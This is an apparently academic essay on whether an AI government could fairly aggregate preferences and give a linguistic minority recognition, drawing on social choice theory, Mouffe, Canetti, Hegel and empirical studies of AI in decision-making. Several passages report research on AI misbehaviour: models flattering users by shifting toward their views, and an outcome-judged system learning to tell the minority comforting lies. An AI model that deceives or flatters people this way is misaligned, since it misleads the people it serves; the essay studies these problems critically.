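Two languages win with 140 points, against 120 for one language and 40 for letting the clerks decide. But in a straight vote between one language and two, one language wins by 60 to 40. The third option changes the result, although nobody ranks it first. If the sixty understood this, they could pretend to like two languages least. One language would then win with 120 points, against 100 for the clerks and 80 for two languages. A majority vote, a Borda count and a weighted sum can therefore give different results for the same residents. Whoever picks the rule and writes the list of options has some power over the outcome before anyone expresses a preference.

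An AI government could also work from what people do. Many systems that learn preferences from behavior assume that people usually choose what they want most, but sometimes slip. The standard formula is

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

where P(c) is the probability that a person makes choice c, E[U(c)] is how much she wants its expected results, and β is how reliably she picks the better option. If β is zero, she chooses at random. Suppose a minority speaker takes the majority-language form nine times in ten. The formula implies that she values it more than the other form by ln 9 divided by β, which is about 2.2 if β is 1 but only 0.55 if β is 4. Her choices alone don't show how strong her preference is, which is what a weighted sum needs to know.

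Her choices may not even show that she prefers the majority's form. She may take it because the clerks process it faster, or because the man behind her sneers at the other one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that behavior alone cannot settle such questions, even if the system favors simple explanations, because the same behavior also fits absurd hypotheses, such as that people are trying to get the opposite of what they want. A designer has to add assumptions about why people act as they do. In a dispute between two groups, each will probably have its own view of why the woman took that form.

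### Preferences about other people

Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, about what we get ourselves, from external preferences, about what others should get. He thought that counting external preferences gives some people's interests extra weight. For example, suppose the province has to choose between books in the two languages, and many of the sixty never read but still ask for majority-language books because they want their own side to have them. Their requests then count in favor of the majority's readers. Minority readers have fewer such supporters, so each of them counts for less in effect.

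Harsanyi wanted to exclude fewer preferences than this. He would have left out antisocial ones, such as those that come from malice or envy, and kept kinder wishes about other people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who favors building AI systems that learn and serve human preferences, also sees antisocial preferences as a difficulty for his approach.

An optimizer that used Dworkin's distinction to remove spite would also remove group loyalty. The retired woman's wish for her grandchildren and her wish that the clerks treat her neighbors with respect are both external preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people's wants often include the interests of others, as in a parent's concern for a child or a feminist's desire to uphold a norm of equality. A system that counted only personal preferences would treat the forty as people who each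 want a readable form, which is close to the individualism Mouffe criticizes.

Harsanyi's approach would keep the woman's loyalty, but the system would have to identify people's motives. It could offer residents a choice like the earlier one, about closing the minority's reading room at no gain to anyone, and ignore the preference of those who would still close it. Residents who knew about the test might hide their hostility by saying the reading room was noisy. Still, the test is reasonable and would catch the most obvious cases.

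It works less well when people care about rank. Some of the sixty may wish the forty no harm and still want their own language to be the only official one. The forty's wish for equal standing is also comparative, because they want the sixty not to rank above them. A filter that removed every comparative preference would remove both wishes. To keep only the wish for equality, the designer would have to decide that it is legitimate and the wish for superiority is not.

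I think most readers would accept that decision, and it is the best reply to the difficulty. Democracies also make such judgments, though usually about laws rather than motives. A ballot cast from spite counts as much as any other, but a constitution can stop the majority from taking away the minority's vote. An AI government could likewise count every preference but rule out some outcomes, for instance by guaranteeing each resident a form she can read. Mouffe could still object that the guarantee takes a side, since the sixty may say that one language for everyone *is* equal treatment.

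### Preferences that the contest creates

A system can count only preferences that exist, and on Mouffe's account of identification, some form only during the conflict. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly object that most methods for aligning AI with human preferences treat those preferences as fixed and unaffected by other people. They argue that people adapt to what is available, drift, learn, reconsider, or deliberately take up a new way of life.

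Suppose a resident has one parent from each group. In January the system asks him about the offices, and he has no opinion. In March a neighbor takes him to a meeting where people describe how the clerks treated their parents. By June he thinks of himself as one of the forty and wants bilingual counters. If his first meeting had been about the cost of translators, he might have joined the other side. The system would get different answers in January and June, and studying him more closely in January would not show which was his real preference.

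One fix is to use informed preferences, meaning what a person would want if she knew more or had thought longer. This would work if the man had only learned that translators were cheaper than he thought. But he has also come to see himself as a member of a group, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that after such a change, a person's preferences are not more informed or more rational than before. Serving his current preferences does not solve the problem either, because the system's actions may change them.

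In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a more ambitious repair, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. The system would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had grown up farther together. It would act where these imagined wishes agreed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it is far from clear how anyone could put this into practice. Suppose somebody could, and applied it to the province, which Yudkowsky did not have in mind. If the two groups had grown up farther together, with the same schools and the same kitchens, they might no longer be two groups. The system would then have answered the forty by imagining a province in which nobody asked their question. If it still imagined two groups, their wishes might never converge. It would then have no agreed wish to act on, and the clerks would go on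 speaking the majority's language.

I find a simpler reply to this second difficulty more convincing. An election also measures preferences on a particular day, after campaigns have changed them. An AI government could let parties campaign for six months before asking people what they want. The man with two parents would have heard both sides. If the system left the campaigns alone, it would be no worse placed than a returning officer to measure preferences. This answers the objection that preferences do not exist before the contest, but it concedes to Mouffe that there has to be a contest.

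### Canetti on the vote

Perhaps the system could let people campaign but skip the vote, since a good forecast made after six months of argument might predict the result almost exactly. The strongest reason to think something would still be missing comes from Canetti's short chapter on parliaments, which Mouffe quotes at length.

Canetti thinks a two-party parliament has the psychology of two opposing armies. In England these armies existed, during the Civil War. A commander tries to have more men than his enemy at the point where they meet, because everyone assumes the larger number will win. Parliament keeps the comparison of numbers but renounces killing. Everybody may already know that one party has 360 members and the other 240, but Canetti says knowing this beforehand is not enough. The vote is "the moment in which the one is really measured against the other". There may be threats,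 abuse and even blows until then, but the counting ends the battle.

Canetti also explains why the losers accept the result. Nobody, he writes, has ever really believed that a decision is wiser because more people voted for it. A vote sets will against will, and each side remains convinced that it is right. An outvoted member gives way because he admits defeat, which is easy because nothing happens to him. He expects to fight many more battles and survive them all. Parliamentary immunity protects him from the government and also from the other members, and Canetti thinks people too often overlook the second protection.

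Elections work in a similar way. In Canetti's example, one candidate gets 17,562 votes and the other 13,204, and the larger side would win if the two fought. Voters may hear every kind of insult about the candidates until they choose, but the moment of casting the vote is "almost sacred", as are the sealed boxes and the count. Canetti says this solemnity comes from renouncing death as a way of deciding. The figures record what killing would have done to each side's strength, so anyone who falsifies them "lets death in again without knowing it".

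Mouffe uses this to illustrate how institutions turn enemies into adversaries. It also fits her argument against both of the models she rejects, because Canetti's members of parliament are neither bargaining over interests nor reasoning towards agreement. She adds a warning from Germany, where, she writes, the Jews became an antagonistic "they" when parliamentary politics collapsed. Only a few pages before the passage she quotes, Canetti instead blames the German inflation, in which the mark fell to a billionth of its former value. In his account, people felt that they had lost their worth along with their money, and looked for somebody they could make worth even less. He doubts that the Nazis could have drawn people into their crimes without the inflation. If he is right, a government that kept prices stable would have removed one of the main causes. This supports competent economic management,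 though Canetti's Germans found the humiliation as hard to forgive as the loss.

Neither Canetti nor Mouffe discusses decisions made by a computer, so this is inference. Suppose the AI government predicts that residents would choose one language by 60 to 40, and announces the rule without holding a vote. Even if the forecast is perfect, in Canetti's terms the two sides have not been measured against each other, so the minority has not lost a battle and has no defeat to admit.

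An optimizer that adds up preferences also claims to have found the best policy, all things considered. A majority that wins a vote claims only to be larger, so the losers can go on thinking that they are right. A minority speaker who accepts the optimizer's claim has to accept that her side's wishes weighed less. If she rejects it, she has to dispute the calculation, but she cannot check the inferred strength of a hundred people's preferences the way she can watch someone count a hundred ballots.

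An AI government could provide some of what Canetti describes without a vote. It could leave its opponents unpunished and promise to reconsider the language rule every four years. It could also hold real elections and carry out the results, but then the voters would choose the policy and the system would administer it. Elections that decide nothing are part of a separate question, whether a government could steer people's passions.

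There are two good objections to giving the vote much importance. The first is that Canetti offers an interpretation but no evidence that people accept defeat because of the ritual. They might accept it because they think the procedure is fair, or because resisting isn't worth the trouble. People also accept plenty of results that involve no staged battle, such as exam marks and court judgments. The second is more serious for the province. Canetti's losers are content partly because they expect to fight again, and presumably to win sometimes. If everyone votes with their own language group, the forty will lose by 60 to 40 every time. Unless eleven of the sixty change sides, the prospect of another vote is little consolation. A Borda count or a weighted sum might give them the bilingual offices that an election never would. An optimizer can produce better results for a permanent minority than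 a majority vote, and Mouffe does not address this when she praises the vote.

### An AI that learned to win votes

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster et al., 2022) describes an experiment that combined the two by training an AI to find a policy that a majority would vote for. The AI used reinforcement learning, which improves a system by trial and error. A large group of people played an online investment game in which each player received some money and could keep it or put it into a common fund for everyone's benefit. The game then paid the proceeds back to the players under two rules, one designed by people and the other by the AI. The AI's rule reduced the initial inequality between players, penalized those who contributed little while benefiting from others, and won the vote.

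The AI's rule depended on relative contributions, the share of their own money that players put in, according to the University of Exeter (2022), whose researchers worked with colleagues from DeepMind, University College London and Oxford. In a hypothetical example, one player starts with 12 coins and puts in 6, while another starts with 3 and puts in all of them. The fund of 9 doubles to 18. A rule that pays in proportion to the number of coins contributed gives the first player 12 and the second 6, so they finish with 18 and 6. A rule that pays in proportion to the share contributed gives the first player 6 and the second 12, so both finish with 12.

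Oliver Hauser, one of the researchers, stressed that the AI found its policies only by learning to maximize human votes, so that people stayed "in the loop". This result supports the case for an optimizer, because the system, without being told what fairness was, found a rule that most players preferred to one that people had designed.

Sætra et al. (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, replied that the method is essentially experimental economics coupled with machine learning, and that calling it democratic is a problem. "Democratic" does seem to be the wrong word, since the players chose between two rules that others had prepared. They did not propose rules, form parties or campaign, and in Mouffe's terms they had no opposed camps to identify with. They differed in money, which the AI could move between them in small amounts.

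In the province, a system trained to win majority votes would learn to please the sixty, since their votes are enough. It might find a popular compromise if some of the sixty cared little about the offices and a lot about the hospital. But if everyone voted by language group, its best policy would be whatever the sixty wanted, and training it on more votes would not help the forty.

Other researchers have tried to produce agreement and not only a majority. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point to work on fine-tuning language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to find agreement among people with diverse preferences. In 2024, Google DeepMind researchers published a system of this type called the Habermas Machine. The name fits because drafting a statement everyone can endorse automates the deliberative model. Such a system could be very useful to the province if the two groups had misunderstood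 each other or overlooked an arrangement that both would like. But where the sixty want to be the only official group and the forty want equality, a statement that both sides accept probably leaves out what they disagree about.

### Negotiated norms instead of a sum

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that aligning a powerful AI with humanity's combined preferences is the wrong aim, partly for practical reasons. A single system that tried to satisfy everyone's preferences would have to infer what everybody wants from limited information, coordinate production and plan under uncertainty. Such problems quickly become too large for any computer to solve, a difficulty economists have long raised against central planning. Markets can sometimes do the same work with exponentially less computation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that no company or state with a realistic chance of building such a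 system has an incentive to make it impartial. They expect the attempt to concentrate power and produce a "tyranny of creator values".

The practical points are weaker against an AI government that decides a limited set of questions, such as which language the tax office uses, because that doesn't require planning an economy. The political point applies more widely, because even a small government needs someone to write its objective, and in the province that person will belong to one of the groups or come from outside.

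They propose that, instead of aggregating preferences, people negotiate standards for each kind of AI system, as they negotiate the rules of the road. Each person affected should be able to accept the standards as justified, "on grounds that none can reasonably reject". People who would never agree on a single scale for ranking all outcomes may still agree on a rule. Where people don't agree on a rule, each side can often run its own system and leave the other alone. They accept that disagreement is dangerous where one party's system seriously harms others, and hope that people will negotiate to avoid the worst results. A system could also follow the norms that people would hypothetically agree on.

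For Mouffe, this proposal replaces one model of politics she criticizes, the market, with another, which relies on terms that no reasonable person could refuse. The province also falls into the hard case, since its two groups have to share one tax office. A hypothetical agreement would be a poor substitute there, because it is another computed result. Still, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see part of the problem. They write that if people are to align AI with standards they would collectively endorse, "we had better make sure that a 'we' exists to endorse them", and they want political institutions that would make such a "we" possible. Mouffe would add that any such "we" will quarrel about what the standards mean.

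Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, agree that aggregated preferences are the wrong target, but for a harsher reason. They think that even coherent and locally legitimate preferences often damage the societies that hold them, and that negotiation among people with bad values may only legitimize those values. They want AI developers to commit to a fixed floor. The system should aim at competence, meaning that it solves the problem, within the constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Above the floor, it can adapt to different values.

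Kazeev and Phan's evidence comes mostly from chatbots. Models that learn from people's approval tend to agree with users who are wrong, because people reward agreement more reliably than correction. They also cite surveys in which people in rich countries got basic facts about the world wrong, such as how many children have been vaccinated. These errors matter for aggregation because Harsanyi's theorem assumes shared beliefs. The French people who rejected a carbon tax because they wrongly expected to lose money did not share the researchers' beliefs about it, and an AI government that added up their preferences would have dropped the tax.

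The proposal's honesty constraint would matter most to the forty. Kazeev and Phan warn that a system judged only by outcomes would learn to tell beneficial lies. It might find, for instance, that the forty calm down when told that bilingual offices are coming soon, whether or not this is true. An honest system could not tell them this if it were false. But the floor does not determine which language the system should use. Both rules can be lawful, and a competent, truthful government could adopt either, so the dispute is among the legitimate disagreements that Kazeev and Phan leave open.

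Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, accept that aggregation is necessary for some purposes but deny that it is enough for pluralism. Suppose a majority speaker and a minority speaker each ask the same AI assistant whether the offices should be bilingual. If it agrees with each user, its answers across the province will reflect residents' views in roughly the right proportions, but no resident will have met an opposing view. They want an assistant to mark the limits of any view it expresses, to point out conflicts between values, and to change its position only for a reason, not because the user is annoyed. In a small test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (198 trials) and GPT-4o (100 trials), they found that both models tended to shift towards the user's view and seldom revised their positions on principle. Newer models may do better. Like Mouffe,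 Vishwarupe and colleagues want disagreement to stay visible. But an assistant that mentions the other side's view is not an adversary, since it has nothing to lose if the user ignores it.

### A view from everywhere

A more hopeful proposal uses language models as a source of impartial judgment. *Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) starts from Rawls's original position, a thought experiment in which people choose the principles of their society without knowing their own class, race, sex, talents or religion. Critics have long doubted that anyone can forget these things, or that a person who did would still understand the harm that others suffer because of them. Neuman suggests combining standpoints instead of removing them. A language model has no class or childhood of its own, but it has learned from the writing of people with a great many identities, so its judgments might offer a "view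 from everywhere".

Neuman cautions that a model might sound impartial because it reasons as Rawls hoped, or because it averages the opinions in its training text, repeats the outlook of educated English-speaking institutions, or uses the vocabulary its developers rewarded. To tell these apart, he proposes giving models the same dilemmas with no assigned identity, with a particular identity, and with the instruction that they do not know who they will be. He would also use invented peoples, the Orins, Belans and Taves, so that models could not rely on what they had read about real groups. In another test, the group that once dominated a society would now be the worst off. A model that responded to disadvantage itself would protect that group, while one that had memorized which groups deserve sympathy would not.

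These are good tests, and the province could use them. If a model recommended two official languages when the minority spoke one real language, but a single official language when it spoke another, that would show it was not impartial. A model that passed would be treating groups consistently, but it could do that by always recommending one official language or by always recommending two. Rawls and Harsanyi both imagined people choosing without knowing who they were, but reached different principles. Neuman concludes that hiding people's identities does not settle the matter by itself.

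He gives the model an advisory role, not a governing one, and says that its recommendation alone cannot make a distribution legitimate. He also says that a government cannot meet its duty to consult a community by asking a model what that community would say, which he calls "technocratic ventriloquism". People have political standing as well as opinions, so even if a model predicted exactly what the forty would say about the tax office, a government that acted on the prediction would not have consulted them.

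## Demands for recognition, and whether an AI government could meet them

Neuman's remark that people have standing as well as opinions comes close to what the forty have been asking for. They want bilingual offices partly to save time, but they also want the rest of the province to acknowledge that they belong there. Political philosophers call this a demand for recognition. Multicultural politics grew out of movements that made such demands in the 1960s, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social and Political Recognition*.

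According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recognition*, a person who recognizes someone notices a fact about her, takes a positive attitude towards her because of it, and often accepts a duty to treat her accordingly. A clerk who writes "minority speaker" on a woman's file has only classified her. He recognizes her if he thinks she has as good a claim as anyone to deal with the office in her own language, and acts on that belief.

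An AI government could do a good deal for the forty without recognizing them. It could raise their welfare, as the higher incomes did. It could tolerate their language by letting them speak it in the queue while leaving the forms unchanged. Toleration sometimes comes from respect, but it can also be a grudging truce. It could redistribute money to them, but this may make recognition harder to get. Nancy Fraser, an American political philosopher, warns that the recipients may come to be seen as "social parasites". If the province paid each of the forty a yearly allowance for private translators, some of the sixty would probably call them that.

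Recognition also differs from what Mouffe calls identification because it has to come from others. A woman can identify with the forty for years while the sixty ignore all of them. Recognition and identification do affect each other, though. While she thinks of herself simply as a taxpayer, a form in the majority language is a nuisance, but once she identifies with the forty, it may become a slight. A lack of recognition can also strengthen identification, because members of a movement recognize each other and so find outsiders' disrespect easier to bear. Mouffe's adversaries, who accept each other's right to fight, also give each other something close to recognition.

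### From Hegel's struggle to Fraser's parity

Hegel thought that people without a government would fight for recognition as well as for self-preservation, the motive Hobbes had in mind. In an early version of Hegel's account, someone attacks his neighbor's property mainly to remind the owner, who overlooked him when taking possession, that he is a person too. In the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), the conflict becomes a fight to the death, in which each person tries to prove that his freedom matters more to him than his life. The winner doesn't get the recognition he fought for, because a dead opponent can't give it and one who gives in becomes a slave, whose recognition is worth nothing to his master.

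Hegel's solution is an institutional order of rights in which people recognize each other as free. Institutions have therefore been part of the theory from early on, alongside face-to-face regard. In the encyclopedia article *Recognition*, Honneth (1998) identifies several levels of recognition in Hegel: the legal or moral kind, and the forms that love and the state provide.

Charles Taylor made recognition central to debates about minorities in *The Politics of Recognition* (1992). He argues that honor in older societies depended on rank, whereas modern societies have split it into equal respect, which everyone can claim, and esteem, which people must earn and may not get. He contrasts a politics of universalism, based on what all people share, with a politics of difference, which calls for acknowledging what is distinctive about a person or culture. The forty could appeal to either. They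 could say that every taxpayer should be able to read the form, or that their language deserves a place in the offices because it is theirs. Taylor also argues that a state may call itself neutral while following the majority's habits, as the province did when its clerks spoke whatever language came naturally to them.

Axel Honneth, a German philosopher, distinguishes three forms of recognition:

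- **Love**, from family and close friends, gives people confidence in themselves.
- **Rights**, which the law grants to everyone equally, give them self-respect.
- **Esteem**, from society at large for what they achieve, gives them a sense that their abilities are worth something.

Honneth thinks that disputes about money are also disputes about recognition, because people are outraged when low pay implies that their work is worthless. Fraser disagrees and treats distribution and recognition as separate matters that usually occur together. For example, a company that closes a factory to raise its profits may harm the workers without looking down on them. Her standard for both is "participatory parity", which means everyone can take part in public life as a peer. For this, people need enough money and a status that does not mark them as lesser. Fraser therefore cares more about whether the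 woman at the tax office can take part on the same terms as her neighbors under its rules and customs than about whether she feels hurt.

### The argument about the recognizer

Hegel's master suggests an argument against any AI government, however generous its policies. *Geist in the Machine* (2026), on AI in teaching and research, quotes a verdict in the same spirit, that AI cannot achieve what Hegel describes. For the province, the argument would go like this:

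1. Recognition counts only if it comes from someone whose regard matters and who could have withheld it.
2. An AI government picks the policy that scores highest, and a policy computed to please people is not regard for them.
3. So bilingual offices that an AI government chose would not give the forty recognition.
4. So their demand would stay unmet, even with every sign in both languages.

Most theories of recognition hold that one party can recognize another only if it understands that the other is free and equal, and if each can hold the other to account. Today's AI systems do not obviously meet these conditions, and whether a future one could is an open question. Some philosophers use a wider idea of recognition, on which we can also recognize animals or landscapes by responding properly to what is valuable in them. This widens what people can recognize, but it does not imply that a landscape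 or a computer can recognize anybody.

### Whose regard matters

The condition that the recognizer could have refused fits love and esteem well, since praise means little from someone who praises everybody. Taylor argues similarly that admiring a culture on demand, or without knowing anything about it, adds to the insult. He asks only for openness and a presumption that traditions with a long history contain something of value.

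The condition does not fit rights. If the forty could vote only in years when an official thought well of them, they would have less recognition than if nobody could refuse them. An optimizer can refuse too easily. In the earlier calculation, it returned the offices to one language as soon as a newspaper made the sixty resent the change a little more. Recognizing people as equals should bind the recognizer even when it is inconvenient, and an optimizer that changes a language's status with the latest survey is not bound. A designer could make the equality of the two languages a constraint that no gain elsewhere can outweigh. The forty would then have something like a right, and the system would no longer be a pure optimizer.

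Psychologists have tested a version of the claim that only some people's regard matters. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker proposed that people care about fair procedures because having a say gives them some control over the result. In 1988, Allan Lind and Tom Tyler added the group-value model, in which people draw part of their self-worth from the groups they belong to, and an authority's treatment of them shows how the group sees them. In their model, people want the authority to be unbiased, to mean well and to show them the respect due to a full member.

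Smith, Tyler and colleagues (1998), in *The Self-Relevant Implications of the Group-Value Model*, tested whether it matters which group an authority represents. In one experiment, 117 students at the University of California, Berkeley took a test of social skills. The professor and the grader came from either Berkeley or its rival, Stanford. The grader either marked the whole test and offered to discuss it afterwards, or glanced at one page and said she had no time for this. Scores of 97 or 43 percent were assigned at random. Across two such experiments and a survey, good treatment was more strongly linked to feeling respected and to higher self-esteem when the authority came from the students' own group.

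Huo, Smith and colleagues (1996), in *Superordinate Identification, Subgroup Identification, and Justice Concerns*, studied a case closer to that of the province. They sent questionnaires to members of four ethnically based unions at a public-sector organization and analyzed 221 accounts of conflicts with a supervisor of another ethnic background. Among employees who identified strongly with the whole organization, the supervisor's treatment of them was a stronger predictor of whether they accepted the decision than the outcome was (standardized weights of 0.54 and 0.26). Among weak identifiers, the outcome was the stronger predictor (0.42, against 0.32 for treatment). Identifying strongly with one's own ethnic group did not change this, as long as the person also identified with the organization. The response rate was only 29 percent, and a one-time survey cannot show whether identification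 caused people to care about treatment.

If the pattern holds for the province, courteous and even-handed treatment could reconcile some of the forty to an unwelcome rule, mainly those who already feel that the province is theirs. Those who feel at home only among the forty would judge the government by what it gave them. The group-value model also raises the question of which group an AI system represents, which nobody has to ask about a human supervisor. If the residents saw the system as the province's own, they might learn something about their place there from how it treated them. If they saw it as a foreign company's product, they would learn little from its courtesy, as with the Stanford grader.

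*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats personhood as a status that a community confers by its practices. A community might similarly agree to treat an AI system's decisions as official acts, and residents might come to see the system as theirs. But the regard would then depend on the community's agreement, and the forty might never have agreed.

Huo and Binning (2008) observe that researchers have used "respect" to mean respectful treatment, being liked or having high status. To measure status recognition, Huo and colleagues asked, among other things, how politely the supervisor had behaved. An AI system can always be polite, so it would score well on that question whether or not it gave people the standing that Hegel and Taylor had in mind.

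### A policy computed to please

An AI government would be less unusual than Premise 2 suggests, because elected politicians also work out what will please people. If a prime minister gave the minority's language official status a month before an election, its speakers might doubt his motives and still celebrate the law.

Disrespect does not require a contemptuous thought either. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article describes an eighteenth-century lord who treats his maid as if she were invisible because that is how lords behave. He may intend no slight, and his contemporaries may call him a decent master, yet he fails to respect her. If a custom can demean someone without anyone intending it, we cannot assume that a rule shows respect only while it has a well-meaning author.

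*Should agentic conversational AI change how we think about ethics?* (2024) partly supports this idea, setting out three classes of duties that would help AI agents treat people respectfully. It borrows the philosopher Stephen Darwall's distinction between appraisal respect, admiration for someone's merits, and recognition respect, giving proper weight to the fact that she is a person. An AI system might give such weight in the sense of never trading a person's basic claims for someone else's convenience. Whether this would be respect or only its outward form depends on whether respect requires an attitude.

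A better case for premise 2 starts from the view, broadly shared by philosophers of recognition, that institutions can disrespect people because they convey and reinforce the attitudes of those who designed or maintain them. So we need to know whose attitudes a computed policy conveys. Suppose the residents of both groups voted to make the AI treat the two languages as equals. The bilingual signs would then express the respect of everyone who voted for the instruction, even though a computer ordered them. If instead a company abroad wrote the objective and the system calculated that two languages would cause the least unhappiness, the signs would not express the respect of anyone in the province.

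*Geist in the Machine* offers a more speculative reply, "nonconscious recognition". It argues that since AI systems learn from what people have written, the "we" that forms each of us includes them in a distorted way, and people who deal with them meet something of their own heritage. This idea is hard to test, and it gives little comfort to the forty if the system learned about their language mainly from texts that the sixty wrote.

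### Official languages and taking part as peers

Much of the recognition that states already give is impersonal. When a country makes a language official, its speakers do not ask whether each member of parliament admires their culture. The same holds for citizenship, legal marriage and the right to wear religious dress at work. The Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit calls a society decent if its institutions do not humiliate people, and an AI government could meet that standard in its dealings with taxpayers, for example. Fraser's standard also concerns institutions and customs, not a ruler's feelings.

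Honneth's wider theory also lends some support to this view, perhaps against his intentions. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026), which adopts Fraser's theory, includes an argument against reducing all injustice to misrecognition. Some people become poor through the ordinary workings of an economy, without anyone slighting them. A follower of Honneth who calls this misrecognition must accept that impersonal structures can give or withhold recognition, and so can't dismiss an AI government merely because it is impersonal.

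Apologies are harder, because an apology is worth something when the people who did wrong, or their successors, accept responsibility. A new AI government could publish the records of how the clerks had treated the forty, and pay compensation, but the clerks committed the wrong, with the approval of many of the sixty. Philosophers disagree about whether even a state can recognize anyone in its own right. Philip Pettit argues that a collective body can act as an agent if its procedures keep its decisions coherent over time. An AI system could probably be more coherent than most parliaments, but that would not make it responsible for what happened before it began operating.

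Fraser's standard also requires that an AI government's services work equally well for everybody. According to *Same violence, different answer* (2026), which compares AI responses to violence against women in different languages, a language model can misrecognize people "at scale", and its safety and cultural alignment vary by language. If the AI gave vaguer tax advice in the minority's language, the forty would be worse off even with bilingual counters. Engineers could reduce this gap, and the province could check for it by asking the AI the same questions in both languages.

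It is much harder for an AI government to let people take part as peers in governing. Giving citizens equal democratic rights is a form of recognition because it treats them as able to judge the common good as well as their own interests. An AI government that reads residents' answers as data about what they want treats them as having only interests. The sixty and the forty would be perfectly equal as participants in government, because neither would govern. This meets Fraser's standard as literally worded, but the public life in which the residents are peers has lost its most important part. If the AI government kept elections, or gave the forty a veto over matters that particularly affect them, as the political theorist Iris Marion Young proposed for oppressed groups, residents would have more to take part in and the AI would have less to decide.

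### What people want from an automated decision

People might want a human involved in a decision only because a human could catch the computer's mistakes, in which case a more accurate system would remove the demand. Or they might want one as a sign of their standing, and then accuracy would not be enough. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) uses an experiment to distinguish these explanations. Earlier research had suggested that people care about more than accuracy. A 2018 study by Reuben Binns and others, which Wang and colleagues cite, took its title from the complaint that an algorithm was "reducing a human being to a percentage".

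In an experiment, 1,919 American job seekers each chose eight times between two hiring systems. The systems varied at random in how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10, 20 or 30 percent) and in whether a human made the decision. They also varied at random in whether applicants could get an explanation, ask for a human evaluation from the outset, or appeal to a human after a rejection, and in whether an independent audit checked for bias.

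| Change to the system | Increase in the chance that people chose it, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30 to 10 percent | 28.5 |
| A human makes the decision, with help from AI | 27.2 |
| Applicants can appeal to a human | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

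Applicants valued an appeal almost equally at error rates between 10 and 30 percent, with any difference falling within a margin the researchers had set in advance as negligible. If applicants wanted an appeal in order to correct mistakes, they should have valued it more when the system made more of them. The value of the audit and of the option to ask for a human also stayed within that margin. Applicants valued a human decision somewhat less at the highest error rate, which also counts against the error-correction account.

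This is good evidence against the idea that people would stop asking to talk to a person if an AI government were accurate enough. It is weaker evidence that they are asking for recognition. Wang and colleagues say that concern for standing, concern for dignity and distrust of unaccountable systems would each produce the same pattern, and that applicants may have doubted that appeals would work in a system full of errors. The choices were also hypothetical, every system made some mistakes, and a rejected applicant can usually try another employer, whereas the forty cannot try another tax office.

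Another of their findings suggests that the number of people using an AI government's services would be a poor measure of its success. On five-point scales, participants rated their intention to apply to employers that use AI at 3.24 on average, but the legitimacy of AI hiring at only 2.85. People will use a system they have doubts about if they can't get something they need without it.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) had 1,198 people in the United Kingdom read short descriptions of how the state handles taxes, welfare benefits and bail. Some read about human officials and others about AI doing routine work with clear benefits. A third set of descriptions added a paragraph on the risk that the government could no longer manage without AI, that people could not effectively challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached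 them.

The descriptions of beneficial AI raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but also increased people's sense that they were losing control, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. When the descriptions included a risk, loss of control rose from 4.14 to about 5.4, and trust fell below the level for human officials. This second comparison is a little unfair to AI, since nobody read about the failings of human officials, who can also be opaque and hard to challenge. The finding for beneficial AI doesn't have that problem, and it suggests that citizens can trust a government more for its results while feeling less in charge of it.

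### What the sixty would have to give

The forty also want recognition from their neighbors, which no administrator can give them. Huo, Binning and Molina (2010) review experiments in which people who felt respected by fellow members of a group thought better of the group and were more willing to work for its goals. An AI government could order the sixty to use bilingual signs, but not to be glad of them. Similarly, in the West Bank and Gaza experiments, the symbolic concession that calmed many of the people who had refused money was a declaration by the other side, and it is hard to see how a mediator's computer could have made it on that side's behalf.

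An AI system might still help neighbors understand each other. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, built a tool for this and tested it on 181 Americans. Participants voted on three proposals, such as a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. To study what helps losers accept a result, the researchers always told participants that the decision had gone against them. About half had first talked for up to 45 minutes with an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. Independently of this, about half saw a display where they could read about other participants on each side of the question and hear recordings of them describing their experiences.

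The display raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of the decision by 0.77. It also made participants see the others as more rational and more worthy of respect, but it didn't make them more curious about the others or more willing to meet them, and it didn't change their views on the proposals. The AI interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations. It had little other effect, except that it seems to have weakened the display's effect on trust, which was only about 0.18 among those who had done the interview. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interview made participants more invested, so losing hurt more.

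The study was small and the defeats were simulated, but its results fit the view that people look for recognition from each other more than from a machine. Being heard by the interviewer affected participants' trust in the result less than hearing other people did. Fulay and colleagues measured how losers saw the other participants, but in the province the forty also need the sixty, who usually win, to listen to them.

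### Doubts about asking a ruler

Some critics think that the forty should not look to any government for recognition, whether or not a computer runs it. In *Red Skin, White Masks: Rejecting the Colonial Politics of Recognition* (2014), Glen Coulthard, a political scientist and member of the Yellowknives Dene First Nation in Canada, argues that when a colonial state recognizes Indigenous peoples, it does so on its own terms and keeps its power over them and their land. Louis Althusser, a French Marxist, had argued more generally that the state uses recognition to make its citizens choose between obedience and social nonexistence.

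An AI government would be open to both charges. It would decide what the forty had to show to count as a language community, and it would keep making the decisions afterwards. The critics might add that a minority grateful for recognition is easier to govern. Still, a people who reject a state's recognition usually have some land, institutions or law of their own to rely on. The forty share a tax office with their neighbors, and if they refused official status for their language, they would mainly be left with forms they cannot read.

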